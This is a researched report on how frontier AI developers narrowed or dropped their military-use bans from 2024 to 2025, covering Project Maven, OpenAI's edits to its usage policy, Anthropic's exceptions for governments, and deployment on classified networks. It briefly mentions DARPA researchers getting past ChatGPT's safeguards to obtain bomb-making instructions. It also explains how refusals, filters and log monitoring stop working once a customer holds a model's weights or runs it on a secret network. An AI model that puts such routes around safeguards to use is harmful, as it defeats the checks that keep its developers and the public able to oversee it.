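# How frontier AI developers dropped or narrowed their bans on military use, 2024–2025

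## What the companies had promised before 2024

Frontier AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (which makes Claude), Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. Before 2024 most of them had published rules against some or all military use of their models. Between January 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI and Google each dropped such a rule, while Anthropic and Meta kept theirs but exempted selected governments. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the government often commits far less than the maximum at signing. The Trump administration has called the department the Department of War since September 2025. Early in 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic clashed over the limits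 Anthropic had kept, and the dispute went to court.

Much of the argument had already taken place once, inside Google, in 2018.

### Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon was collecting far more drone video than its analysts could watch. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up a team to have software review some of it. The founding memo, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team* (2017), called the effort Project Maven. The team's first task was to "augment or automate" the processing of drone footage from the campaign against Islamic State. The project used computer vision, in which people label the objects in many images and a neural network learns from these examples to mark similar objects in new footage.

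Colonel Drew Cukor, who led the team, described the plan at a conference that summer. The software would start with 38 classes of object, and Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. He said AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon", but he also spoke of increasing "the ability of weapon systems to detect objects". Google's staff later argued about how far detecting an object was from attacking it.

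Google signed an 18-month contract in September 2017. Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, later described the deal as limited. In *Incorporating Google's AI Principles into Google Cloud*, Greene (2018) wrote that it covered drone footage and "low-res object identification", and that "saving lives was the overarching intent". The public learned of the contract only in March 2018, through the press. The Intercept (2019) reports that Google told its employees the contract was "only" worth $9 million, but leaks then showed that senior executives saw potential for $250 million a year.

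Google employees wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* reprints much of their letter. Greene had assured them that the technology would not fly drones or launch weapons. They answered that this ruled out only a narrow set of uses, and that "once it's delivered it could easily be used to assist in these tasks". They wanted Google to cancel the project and publish a policy that "neither Google nor its contractors will ever build warfare technology".

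The reported number of people who signed varies by date and newspaper. The New York Times' *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* gave the first count, more than 3,100, that April. At the start of June, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported almost 4,000 out of 85,000 employees at Alphabet, Google's parent company, or roughly one in twenty, and Fortune (2018) reported more than 4,000. The highest figure, more than 4,600, comes from one unnamed person in Firstpost's *Google to not renew contract with the US military for Project Maven*. At least a dozen employees resigned.

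They got part of what they had asked for. On 1 June 2018 Greene told cloud staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not seek a follow-on. Google did not cancel the contract, and Trope thinks it probably had no right to. On 7 June Google published its AI principles, which set out seven objectives and a short list of applications it would not build, including weapons and some kinds of surveillance. Pichai called the principles "concrete standards" that would govern research and products. In the same post he said Google would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

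Over the next three years, according to Trope, Google won work on spotting corrosion on Navy ships, maintaining Air Force aircraft and securing cloud systems for the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit. It also won part of a large CIA cloud contract. The Pentagon had no shortage of other suppliers. The head of the Defense Innovation Unit said at an event in late 2019 that 60 companies had applied for the unit's latest AI project, and regarded Google's retreat as unrepresentative of Silicon Valley. At the same event, Peter Thiel, a cofounder of the defence software company Palantir, argued that a company choosing between the American and Chinese governments always acts ethically by working with the American one.

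### What each company said it was for

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and its 2018 Charter has the most sweeping language of the three developers whose statements matter most here. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people. In the Charter, OpenAI wrote, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is an obligation, like that of a trustee or company director, to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. OpenAI also pledged not to enable uses of the technology that "harm humanity or unduly concentrate power".

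The Charter does not mention armies or weapons. It could be read as a ban on military work or, with about as much support in the text, as a reason to arm democracies before their rivals get ahead.

Anthropic stated its purpose in its incorporation papers. The earliest version filed in Delaware, from 2021, commits the company to develop advanced AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity"; later versions replace that phrase with "the long term benefit of humanity" (Willison, 2026). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may pursue the stated mission and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, alongside stockholders' profit (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023).

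Google claimed less than OpenAI and Anthropic did. Its mission, as restated in its *AI Principles 2022 Progress Update*, is "to organize the world's information and make it universally accessible and useful", which describes a product more than a duty. The promise closest to theirs is the first of Google's 2018 objectives, "Be socially beneficial", which committed it to proceed only where, in its own judgment, the likely benefits substantially exceeded the foreseeable risks.

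Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* helps explain why promises like these matter, even though they are easy to write. Customers, workers and suppliers can bargain with a corporation over terms, but the general public has no contract with it and so cannot charge for the harm it suffers or pay for the good it receives. One of Anthropic's examples of such a harm is "national security risks from weapons manufacturers". Company law does little to fix this, because although the directors of a public benefit corporation may weigh the public's interests, only stockholders can elect, remove or sue them. Anthropic's remedy was a trust of five people with no financial stake in the company, who would in time choose a majority of its board. A large enough supermajority of stockholders can still change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

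The public has to take a developer's word for many things, and governments partly do too. When a developer advises legislators on which rules AI needs, or tells citizens that a dangerous technology is safer in its hands than in someone else's, people listen partly because they believe it acts for the benefit of others as well as its owners. If they stop believing that, they will treat its advice as ordinary lobbying.

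Refusing paid work is one of the few ways a company can publicly earn trust in its promises, because it loses revenue by doing so. Google gave up a possible $250 million a year when it left Project Maven, but this is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks. The company left only after thousands of employees had objected, and its cloud division was still pursuing a Pentagon computing contract worth billions.

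Gioino (2026) reported that OpenAI removed all safety language from its mission statement when it restructured as a for-profit company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, keeps the Charter's line about benefiting all of humanity but has no counterpart to its line about fiduciary duty. However, it commits OpenAI to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change", which the Charter did not.

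### Where a limit on use can sit

A company that wants to keep its models out of weapons, for example, can put the limit in a published policy, a signed contract, or the product itself. These can offer quite different protection even when the wording is identical.

Published policies are the easiest to read and to change. A usage policy tells customers what they may do with a company's models, while AI principles like Google's bind only the company itself. The company can rewrite either at any time without asking anyone. Google reserved that freedom from the start, promising "a willingness to adapt our approach as we learn over time". Outsiders can compare the old and new versions, but they usually cannot find out whether the company ever turned a customer away under the rule or quietly made an exception.

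A signed contract binds the customer as well, and usually neither side can change it alone. If the customer breaks a limit, the company has a legal claim. But outsiders seldom see the text (the Maven contract is still not public), so they depend on what the two parties choose to reveal. Trope explains that where the standard federal procurement rules apply, a contractor must "proceed diligently" with the work until a dispute is resolved, so a company that believes the Pentagon has broken a limit may have to keep supplying it in the meantime. Stopping work also damages a contractor's performance record, which officials consult when they judge its later bids.

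Developers can also use technical safeguards, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, placing a filter in front of it, or reading the usage logs and cutting off an account. These do not rely on the customer's good faith, as long as the developer runs the machines and keeps the safeguards switched on. On a classified network, a government system cleared for secret information, the supplier usually sees little of how people use its product. A customer that holds the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network, can retrain it to stop refusing. Outsiders can test the public version of a model, but not the version that an army uses. Even with full access to the logs, a developer would find that a request to locate every truck in an hour of video looks much the same whether the customer plans to send the trucks aid or attack them.

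The last months of Google's Maven contract show how much these limits can differ. Google had AI principles and let the contract lapse, but in 2019 Kent Walker, its head of global affairs, told staff in an email obtained by The Intercept that another company would take over the work and run some of it on ordinary Google Cloud computing. Google's internal ethics review had approved the new contractor. Walker presented the handover as consistent with the AI principles, and read literally it may have been, since Google was now renting out general computing power instead of supplying AI. Greene had warned the year before that "we can not control all downstream uses of our technology."

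### What US policy says about autonomous weapons

The Pentagon has its own limits on autonomous weapons. Since 2012, Directive 3000.09 has governed how the US military develops and uses them. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes three levels of autonomy. A person chooses the targets of a semi-autonomous weapon. An operator-supervised weapon chooses its own targets, but a person can step in to halt it. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the revised text, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". But an official told Breaking Defense at the time of the revision that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon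 system". Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need. "Appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and a commander may exercise the required judgment in deciding where and when to release a weapon, without approving each strike.

The directive covers only weapons, so a language model that helps an analyst rank possible targets probably falls outside it. It is also department policy, which the executive branch can rewrite. If a company ties its own limit to the directive, that limit changes whenever the directive does. The 2023 text was in force through all the policy changes of 2024 and 2025, but on 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered an update, as Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, noted in a worried letter to the defense secretary. The memorandum, as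 quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, gave the Pentagon 90 days to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that days later a Senate committee endorsed a draft defense bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into statute.

### Four questions for a change of wording

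A rule can sound broad and forbid rather little. Greene's assurance about Maven excluded flying drones and launching weapons but left open everything else that comes before a launch. When a company deletes a ban, it sometimes opens up new work and sometimes only acknowledges work already under way. A ban on mass domestic surveillance, meaning large-scale monitoring by a government of people within its own country, does not protect people abroad, who are the more usual subjects of military intelligence. It is also unclear who can enforce a limit if the company can rewrite its policy, the public cannot read the contract, and the model runs on a network that its maker cannot see into.

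## OpenAI deletes "military and warfare" from its usage policy, January 2024

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2023) barred customers from using its models for "activity that has high risk of physical harm", with examples including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Other entries, such as "high risk government decision-making" and activity that violates people's privacy, would have ruled out some military work even without the explicit ban.

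OpenAI rewrote its usage policy on 10 January 2024 and removed the phrase "military and warfare". The new page began with a short set of rules for all users, followed by extra rules for developers who build products on the models. One general rule was not to "use our service to harm yourself or others". Its examples of harm included using the service to "develop or use weapons", injure people, destroy property or breach the security of computer systems without authorization. The new text on weapons was slightly broader than the old, since it covered using them as well as developing them.

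OpenAI did not announce the deletion. In its changelog, it wrote only that the update made the policies "clearer" and added "more service-specific guidance". The change was easy to miss in such a large rewrite. Bai (2024) logged the edit for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms. In *OpenAI introduces acceptable uses for API and custom GPTs*, Bai described a re-sorting of "preexisting restrictions" and did not mention the military. The Intercept reported the deletion the same week in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*.

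OpenAI spokesperson Niko Felix first told The Intercept that the company had wanted "universal principles" that people could easily remember, now that everyday users could build their own versions of ChatGPT. Felix wrote that "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. Felix would not say whether this principle covered all military use, but said OpenAI prohibited any use of its technology, "including by the military", for weapons, injury or destruction.

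In a later email, Felix gave a different reason, saying OpenAI wanted to pursue "national security use cases that align with our mission", such as cybersecurity tools built with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. OpenAI told Engadget that it was already doing this work and that it "was not clear" whether the old policy's ban on "military" use would have allowed it (*OpenAI's policy no longer explicitly bans the use of its technology*).

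On 16 January Anna Makanju, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, gave more detail at the World Economic Forum in Davos. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Is Working With US Military on Cybersecurity Tools* (2024), the company was helping DARPA with its AI Cyber Challenge and had held early talks with the government about preventing suicide among veterans. Futurism quotes Makanju as saying that OpenAI previously had "what was essentially a blanket prohibition on military", which many people thought ruled out such projects. Semafor reported that she also said the ban on developing weapons would stay.

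Readability explains why OpenAI rewrote the policy, but it hardly explains the deletion of "military and warfare". OpenAI kept the reference to weapons, and three more words would not have made the page harder to read. The second explanation is a real reason to change the rule, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it was providing "clarity". If the old rule was a blanket ban, OpenAI had lifted it, and if the rule was unclear, OpenAI could have added an exception for cyber defence.

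The DARPA work was also under way when OpenAI defended the edit, so the new text at least partly reflected what the company was already doing. The Washington Times (2024) asked whether DARPA had broken the old rules in another project, in which researchers got past ChatGPT's safeguards and obtained bomb-making instructions. OpenAI replied with its statement about clarity.

### Four tasks under the old text and the new

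Suppose an army wanted to use OpenAI's models for four jobs, from routine paperwork to choosing what to attack.

| Task | Before 10 January 2024 | From 10 January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Processing supply orders | Banned if "military" covered every military customer; otherwise unclear | Allowed, but unclear for orders of weapons |
| Defending a computer network | Same doubt | Allowed |
| Translating intercepted messages | Probably banned | Unclear |
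| Ranking targets for attack | Banned | Probably banned, but unclear if an officer makes the final choice |

Most of the doubt in the middle column comes from where "military and warfare" appeared in the policy. OpenAI listed it as an example of activity with a high risk of physical harm. That could mean OpenAI considered all military use dangerous and banned all of it, or that it banned only dangerous military activity and allowed uses such as running an army's payroll. Makanju's phrase "blanket prohibition" fits the first reading, while the company's phrase "not clear" leaves the second open.

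Read strictly, the old policy barred an army from using ChatGPT to order boots. The January 2024 text allows this because it harms nobody. It was less clear whether an army could use ChatGPT to order artillery shells, since the 2024 rule mentioned developing and using weapons but not buying them. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, closes that gap by banning "weapons development, procurement, or use".

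The new text plainly permits network defence, the use that OpenAI itself cited. It is less clear about attacks on someone else's network. OpenAI banned only "unauthorized" breaches of security and did not explain whose authorization counts, so a military hacker's orders might be enough.

OpenAI said in January 2024 that its policy still forbade "communications surveillance". If an army taps a phone line and asks the model only to translate the recording, the request could be read as part of the surveillance or simply as translation. In October 2024, OpenAI named translation as a national security use it might support, but did not discuss where the translated words came from.

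Ranking targets comes closest to what the harm rule is meant to prevent, because someone who asks which of ten buildings to bomb first wants help injuring people. The public version of ChatGPT refused when The Intercept (2026) asked it to help prioritize targets for drone strikes. A military lawyer could still argue that a list is not a weapon and that the officer who reads it makes the decision. OpenAI (2026) also wrote that its policies "have long prohibited" automating high-stakes decisions in areas like national security "without appropriate human review". That safeguard would not settle the matter, because an army that has an officer check each target before a strike could say that it complies.

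### The objections and the reply

Heidy Khlaaf, then engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, had written a 2022 paper with OpenAI researchers that flagged the risk of military use. She told The Intercept that the old policy clearly ruled out weapons development and warfare, while the new one "emphasizes flexibility and compliance with the law". Much of what armies do is lawful, so a rule based on legality would prohibit little of it. Khlaaf also expected that the models' biases and invented answers would make military operations less precise and lead to more civilian deaths.

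The prediction about accuracy depends on how good the models are and what armies use them for. Models have improved a great deal since early 2024, and a mistake in a routine task such as ordering boots is unlikely to kill anyone. The point about legality applies however good the models become, but it describes only part of the new policy, which still banned developing weapons even where that is lawful.

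Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, said that narrowing the ban from "military and warfare" to "weapons" let OpenAI support "operational infrastructures" as long as it did not help develop weapons in a narrow sense. Suchman thought it would be "disingenuous" to supply such systems and claim no part in the weapons, because a weapon works only as part of a larger system that includes command and control. This objection applies however accurate the models become. It also implies that the ban should cover the military as an institution, as the old one did, and anyone who accepts that would have to refuse the project on veteran suicide if it came from the Pentagon.

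Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, said it was a "notable moment" to remove "military and warfare" from the policy because armies were already using AI to target civilians in Gaza. Myers West also said the new language was vague and left open how OpenAI would enforce it.

OpenAI could reply that a blanket ban needlessly blocks some work. The DARPA project was meant to secure open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on, which protects civilians as much as soldiers. Fox Walker, an analyst at the research company GlobalData, told the news outlet Verdict that AI could help military leaders with tasks such as budgeting without hurting anyone or creating new weapons, Army Technology reported. Walker also thought the new rules could well increase the use of AI in defence. A rule based on harm is closer to what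 most people object to than a rule based on the customer, which would cover an army's accountants as well as its bomber crews.

This is a good argument against a blanket ban, but it does not justify what OpenAI put in its place. The company could have kept the ban and listed exceptions. Outsiders can often find out that an army has signed a contract, so they can check whether a company is following a ban on military customers. To check a ban on harm, they would need to know what the army did with the model, and they almost never have that information.

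### Enforcement and the route through Microsoft

It is doubtful that OpenAI ever enforced the old ban. In March 2023 Phillip Chudoba, an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses maps and satellite images for the US military and spy agencies, told a conference that he expected to combine the agency's data with "some of that ChatGPT sort of stuff". OpenAI's policy at the time allowed it to demand changes from customers who broke the rules and to close their accounts. When The Intercept asked how OpenAI would apply the policy to the agency, a spokesperson sent a link to the policy and declined to say more (*Can the Pentagon Use ChatGPT?*, 2023). In January 2024 The Intercept looked through the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site and found signs that US military personnel were already using the technology for paperwork. None of The Intercept's reports on the ban describes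 a military customer that OpenAI had refused or cut off.

By then armies could also get the models without dealing with OpenAI. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, resells them through its Azure cloud service. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Is Bringing OpenAI’s GPT-4 AI Model to US Government Agencies* (2023) reported that Microsoft made GPT-4 and GPT-3 available to US government customers in June 2023, seven months before OpenAI dropped its ban on military use. An official at the Defense Technical Information Center, the part of the Pentagon that collects and shares military research, confirmed that the center would experiment with the models.

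The ban may not have applied to military customers who used OpenAI's tools through Microsoft. Microsoft later told The Intercept that if the Pentagon used an OpenAI tool under a contract with Microsoft, Microsoft's usage policies would govern. Microsoft openly promotes military uses of its AI.

The technical set-up also made checking difficult. When Microsoft announced the government service, it recommended that agencies apply to change the content filters and switch off the logging of their data. If Microsoft agreed, it would store neither the prompts nor the answers. That is a sensible precaution for government secrets, but it would leave Microsoft no logs to search later for signs of misuse.

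In October 2023, Microsoft suggested using DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures for training "battle management systems". Commanders use this software to follow a battle and coordinate troop movements, artillery fire and the choice of targets for air strikes. Artificial pictures of tank columns or landing strips could teach such a system to recognize real ones. The Intercept's *Microsoft Pitched OpenAI’s DALL-E as Battlefield Tool for U.S. Military* (2024) traces the proposal to slides from a training seminar on AI for the Defense Department, which the US Space Force hosted in Los Angeles. Poulson, in *'Your AI is Your Rifle'*, dates the presentation to 17 October, roughly three months before OpenAI dropped the ban.

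Microsoft said it had not begun any such work and that the slide showed a "potential" use, although the slide labeled the uses "common". OpenAI said it had no part in the pitch, had sold nothing to the Defense Department and had no evidence that anyone had used its models this way. According to The Intercept, however, OpenAI also presented at the seminar. Brianna Rosen, an Oxford researcher who had worked on the US National Security Council, thought no company could be confident its tools would stay out of violence unless governments guaranteed in writing not to harm civilians with them. She doubted that even such a guarantee would be legally binding.

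The January 2024 edit may have changed very little for military customers who bought through Microsoft, but it allowed OpenAI to pursue its own dealings with the Pentagon without breaking a published rule.

The US military's access to OpenAI's models through Microsoft nevertheless kept expanding. According to Lazzaro's *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* (2024), Microsoft and Palantir agreed in August 2024 to offer US defence and intelligence agencies AI services built around GPT-4 on classified networks. In September the Pentagon cleared Microsoft's OpenAI service for sensitive but unclassified work. Clearances for secret and top secret networks followed early in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (2025).

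The buyers included combatant commands. The Intercept (2024) obtained a document dated 30 September 2024 in which US Africa Command, which runs American military operations on the continent, explained why it wanted to buy cloud services, including OpenAI's software, directly from Microsoft. The command called this access "essential" to its mission, and the purchase was worth less than $15 million. Khlaaf, by then chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, called the plan "extremely alarming" in a comment the institute published, because the tools "consistently fabricate outputs".

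Customers abroad also used the models. An Associated Press investigation in Fortune (2025) found that the Israeli military's use of Microsoft and OpenAI technology in March 2024 was nearly 200 times its level before the week leading up to the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. The figure combines the two companies' tools, so it doesn't isolate the growth in use of OpenAI's models.

### The framework of October 2024

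OpenAI was also seeking defence customers. Lazzaro reported that by mid-October 2024 the company had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that helps federal agencies buy software quickly, and had hired its new head of information security from Palantir.

A week later, on 24 October, OpenAI (2024) published a framework for choosing among military and intelligence projects. The White House released a National Security Memorandum the same day on how the government should use AI and with what safeguards. OpenAI had already been working on the framework for several months. It welcomed the memorandum because it "opens up the potential to support more national security work", and argued that democracies should lead in developing AI.

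The framework names four values. OpenAI takes "democratic values" to mean that AI should promote freedom, protect individual rights and foster innovation. "Safety" means protecting people from harm, and "responsibility" means using AI for the common good. "Accountability" means that all uses of AI, especially by governments, should be subject to oversight, clear guidelines and ethical standards. The company's product policy and national security teams lead a formal review of each proposed use against these values and the usage policy.

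None of the four values identifies a use that OpenAI would refuse. An officer who wanted help with targeting could appeal to "safety", since more accurate strikes might spare civilians. OpenAI's examples are more informative. The company was already working with DARPA on cyber defence, with the US Agency for International Development on paperwork, and with Los Alamos National Laboratory on bioscience research. It could imagine helping with logistics, translation, scientific research, and studying and reducing harm to civilians.

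A review before each deal is more than OpenAI had promised in its January policy. But the reviewers work for OpenAI, which would earn money from the deals, and the company did not commit to publishing their decisions. The framework covers OpenAI's "partnerships", but OpenAI did not say whether this included armies that bought the same models from Microsoft.

In the same post, OpenAI summarized its usage policy as forbidding anyone to "harm people, destroy property, or develop weapons". This left out the January rule's ban on using weapons. OpenAI had not changed the rule, so the omission may just be loose wording, but OpenAI's next military partnership raised the question of whether the policy still forbade using weapons.

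### The Anduril partnership

On 4 December 2024, OpenAI and the American defence company Anduril Industries announced that they would work together on defending US and allied forces against drones. They did not disclose financial terms. According to Albon, Anduril had a $250 million contract in late 2024 to deliver 500 of its Roadrunner counter-drone systems, and another for $100 million to expand a network that passes data between military units.

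According to Anduril's press release, the companies would combine OpenAI's models with Anduril's hardware and Lattice software, and train the models on Anduril's records of drone threats and operations. The models were meant to pull together urgent data quickly, reduce the load on human operators, and help the military "detect, assess and respond to" dangerous aircraft in real time. Brian Schimpf, Anduril's chief executive, spoke of "faster, more accurate decisions in high-pressure situations".

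This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the January rule. An interceptor that brings down a drone is a weapon, so an operator who fires one based on a model's assessment has used the model to help use a weapon. The rule also prohibited destroying property, and a drone is property. The wording that OpenAI quoted to reporters in January has no exception for self-defence.

A defender of the partnership would argue that the rule is meant to prevent harm to people, and that shooting down an unmanned aircraft need not hurt anyone and may save the people it was about to hit. Armed drones had already attacked US and allied forces in the Middle East. The release does not define "respond", which might also mean jamming a drone's signal or sounding an alarm. A company can much more easily justify protecting an army's bases from drones than helping the army choose whom to bomb.

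In the release, Sam Altman said the partnership would help ensure that "OpenAI technology protects U.S. military personnel". The release does not mention the ban on developing or using weapons or explain how the project complied with it.

The defensive purpose restricts use less than it appears to. In the release, Anduril lists "legacy manned platforms", meaning older crewed aircraft, among the threats. The companies said they would focus on unmanned aircraft, but software that can track and assess a drone may well help against a piloted aircraft too. Armies also describe many attacks as protecting their troops, including attacks on enemy drone launch sites. Some of those attacks would be allowed if a protective purpose is enough to satisfy the rule.

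OpenAI could instead say that its models only inform the operator, who decides whether to fire. Suchman had rejected that distinction in January, and it would equally allow a model that ranks targets for an officer. The narrowest reading that permits the partnership is that OpenAI's models may help destroy unmanned machines that are attacking someone. That rule would be defensible and much stricter than the other two, but OpenAI did not write it into its policy.

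OpenAI's policy in force since November 2026 bans weapons use, "including conventional weapons", and national security work "without our review and approval". It also lets OpenAI grant chosen partners "case-by-case exceptions" to some of its restrictions, on conditions that OpenAI sets. A project like Anduril's no longer has to fit the wording of the weapons ban if OpenAI agrees to exempt it.

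## Anthropic and Meta keep their rules and exempt chosen governments, 2024–2025

OpenAI changed a rule that applied to all its customers. Anthropic and Meta instead kept their public rules and granted particular governments usage exceptions, which excuse them from part of those rules. The published rules still apply to everyone else, while the exempt governments work under separate terms that outsiders usually cannot read.

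An exception had different effects at the two companies because they distribute their models differently. Anthropic sells access to Claude without giving customers the model's weights. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for anyone who accepted a licence, so an army could run Llama even if it ignored the licence.

### Whether Anthropic ever banned military use

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September of that year, did not bar armies as customers and did not contain the words "military" or "warfare". It prohibited particular uses, including some that matter a great deal to armies. Nobody could use Claude to "design, market, help distribute or utilize weapons", or to track a person's location or communications without consent. Businesses could not gather information on people in order to target them, and Anthropic's examples included "battlefield management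 applications". Police could use Claude for very little beyond office work and searches for missing people.

An army could therefore have used Claude to order boots without breaking Anthropic's rules, but it is doubtful that OpenAI's policy at the time allowed the same use. Anthropic may have had a broader ban earlier. A copy of its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023) on Thomson Reuters' website is labeled "Version 1.4", so there were probably earlier versions.

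Anthropic replaced this text on 6 June 2024 with its *Usage Policy* (2024), which introduced separate terms for governments. The current *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, which tracks changes to the text.

| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No designing, marketing, helping to distribute or using them | No producing, modifying, designing, marketing or distributing them | Also no testing them, and no software for targeting, fire control or engagement |
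| Tracking people without consent | Banned; businesses also could not use Claude for "battlefield management applications" | Banned, with battlefield management as an example for all users | Also covers property, online activity and data collected earlier |
| Police work | US agencies could do office tasks, look for missing people and run similar analysis | Much the same, without the limit to US agencies | No decisions on whom to investigate or arrest, and no monitoring in investigations |
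| Separate terms for governments | Not mentioned | Allowed if Anthropic judges the safeguards adequate | Same as June 2024 |

Anthropic had no blanket ban on military use in September 2023, and its public rule on weapons is now much more detailed than it was then, so "retreat" describes this record poorly. Anthropic also notes in its current policy that it does not "categorically prohibit use by any particular industry". In June 2024, however, it gave up having a single set of rules for everyone. From then on, a government could negotiate terms not open to other customers.

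The June 2024 rewrite also dropped the word "utilize" from the weapons rule, so the new text covered making and selling weapons but no longer explicitly covered using them. The omission may have been an editing mistake. Anthropic still banned promoting or facilitating "any act of violence", which would cover many uses of a weapon, and it continued to describe its policy as a ban on "the design or use of weapons".

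### The exceptions of June 2024

Under the new clause, Anthropic may sign contracts that "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it considers the contract's limits and safeguards adequate to mitigate the harms that the general policy addresses. Anthropic can make that judgment without outside approval.

Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained how the company was using the clause. Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3 Sonnet had become available to US intelligence agencies through an Amazon marketplace and to other government users through GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. "Carefully selected government agencies" could also use Claude for "legally authorized foreign intelligence analysis", for example to combat human trafficking, to identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or to warn of possible military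 activity early enough for diplomats to prevent it.

Anthropic wrote that all its other restrictions remained, including those on disinformation campaigns, the design or use of weapons, censorship and malicious cyber operations. A TechCrunch report, *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI*, adds domestic surveillance to the list.

Anthropic's examples are among the least controversial things an intelligence agency does, and they make the exception look smaller than it is. Much foreign intelligence consists of finding out, without people's consent, where they are and what they tell each other. The general policy forbids doing this to anyone, so an exception for foreign intelligence analysis has to lift at least part of the ban for people outside the United States.

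The line between analysis and the use of a weapon is also unclear. Suppose Claude reads a thousand intercepted messages and reports that an armoured brigade is gathering near a border. A diplomat could use that report to head off an invasion, and an air force could use it to plan a strike. Anthropic mentions only the diplomatic use. The strike would presumably break the ban on using weapons if Claude picked the targets, but the ban applies much less clearly if an officer picks them from Claude's report. Google's employees had made the same objection to Project Maven.

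It is also unclear whether the rule on battlefield management still applies to an agency that has permission to track people for foreign intelligence. Anthropic had included battlefield management in the same sentence as the ban on tracking people, as an example of what that ban covered. The post did not mention battlefield management.

Anthropic did not name the agencies. TechCrunch quotes its terms, which list "the extent of the agency's willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue" as one factor in choosing them. That is a sensible factor when Anthropic cannot inspect the customer's work, though an agency can engage in dialogue and still mislead the company.

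The post may also not cover every exception. Anthropic introduced the foreign intelligence terms with the words "for example" and did not promise to publish others. Readers can conclude from the post that the ban on weapons remained in the contracts Anthropic was describing, but not that every later contract contains it.

Anthropic also limited the exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2 under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous. TechCrunch reports that the terms excluded models that "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" or show "low-level autonomous capabilities". This was a real restriction in June 2024, but Anthropic described it as the position "at present", and such a limit becomes more restrictive as models improve.

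### Claude on a secret network

On 7 November 2024 Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services announced that they would offer the Claude 3 and 3.5 models to US intelligence and defence agencies. Palantir had sold data analysis software to those agencies for years. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) explained that such a partner was useful because firms that have already mastered the government's complicated contracting rules have a head start.

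Anthropic supplied the model, Claude. Officials used it through Palantir's AI Platform, where they could combine it with their own data. Palantir hosted the system on Amazon's cloud, in an environment that the Pentagon had accredited at Impact Level 6, according to Business Wire's *Anthropic and Palantir Partner to Bring Claude AI Models to AWS*. Impact Level 6 covers information classified up to "secret", one step below "top secret".

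According to Scientific American, Claude was by public accounts the first large language model to operate inside classified systems. Microsoft and Palantir had agreed three months earlier to offer GPT-4 on classified networks, so whether Claude was first depends on when each product went into use.

The partners said Claude would process large amounts of data, find patterns, speed up document review and help officials make "more informed decisions in time-sensitive situations while preserving their decision-making authorities". They did not say what the decisions would be about. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut part of its underwriting from two weeks to three hours, and that Palantir was now giving "this same asymmetric AI advantage to the U.S. government and its allies".

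This pitch was broader than Anthropic's in June. It presented foreign intelligence analysis as one use among several, included defence agencies as well as intelligence agencies, and mentioned neither the usage policy nor the exceptions. The contractual terms may not have changed, since companies often describe a product more loosely in a press release than in a contract. But a defence official who read only the release would not learn that Anthropic prohibited using Claude with weapons.

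Anthropic says in its public policy that it uses detection and monitoring to enforce its rules and may cut off customers who break them. It could not do either on the Pentagon's classified networks. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the company told a federal appeals court it had no visibility into its models, no technical ability to control them and no "kill switch" once the Pentagon deployed them. According to Newsday (2026), the company also said it could not manipulate Claude on those networks.

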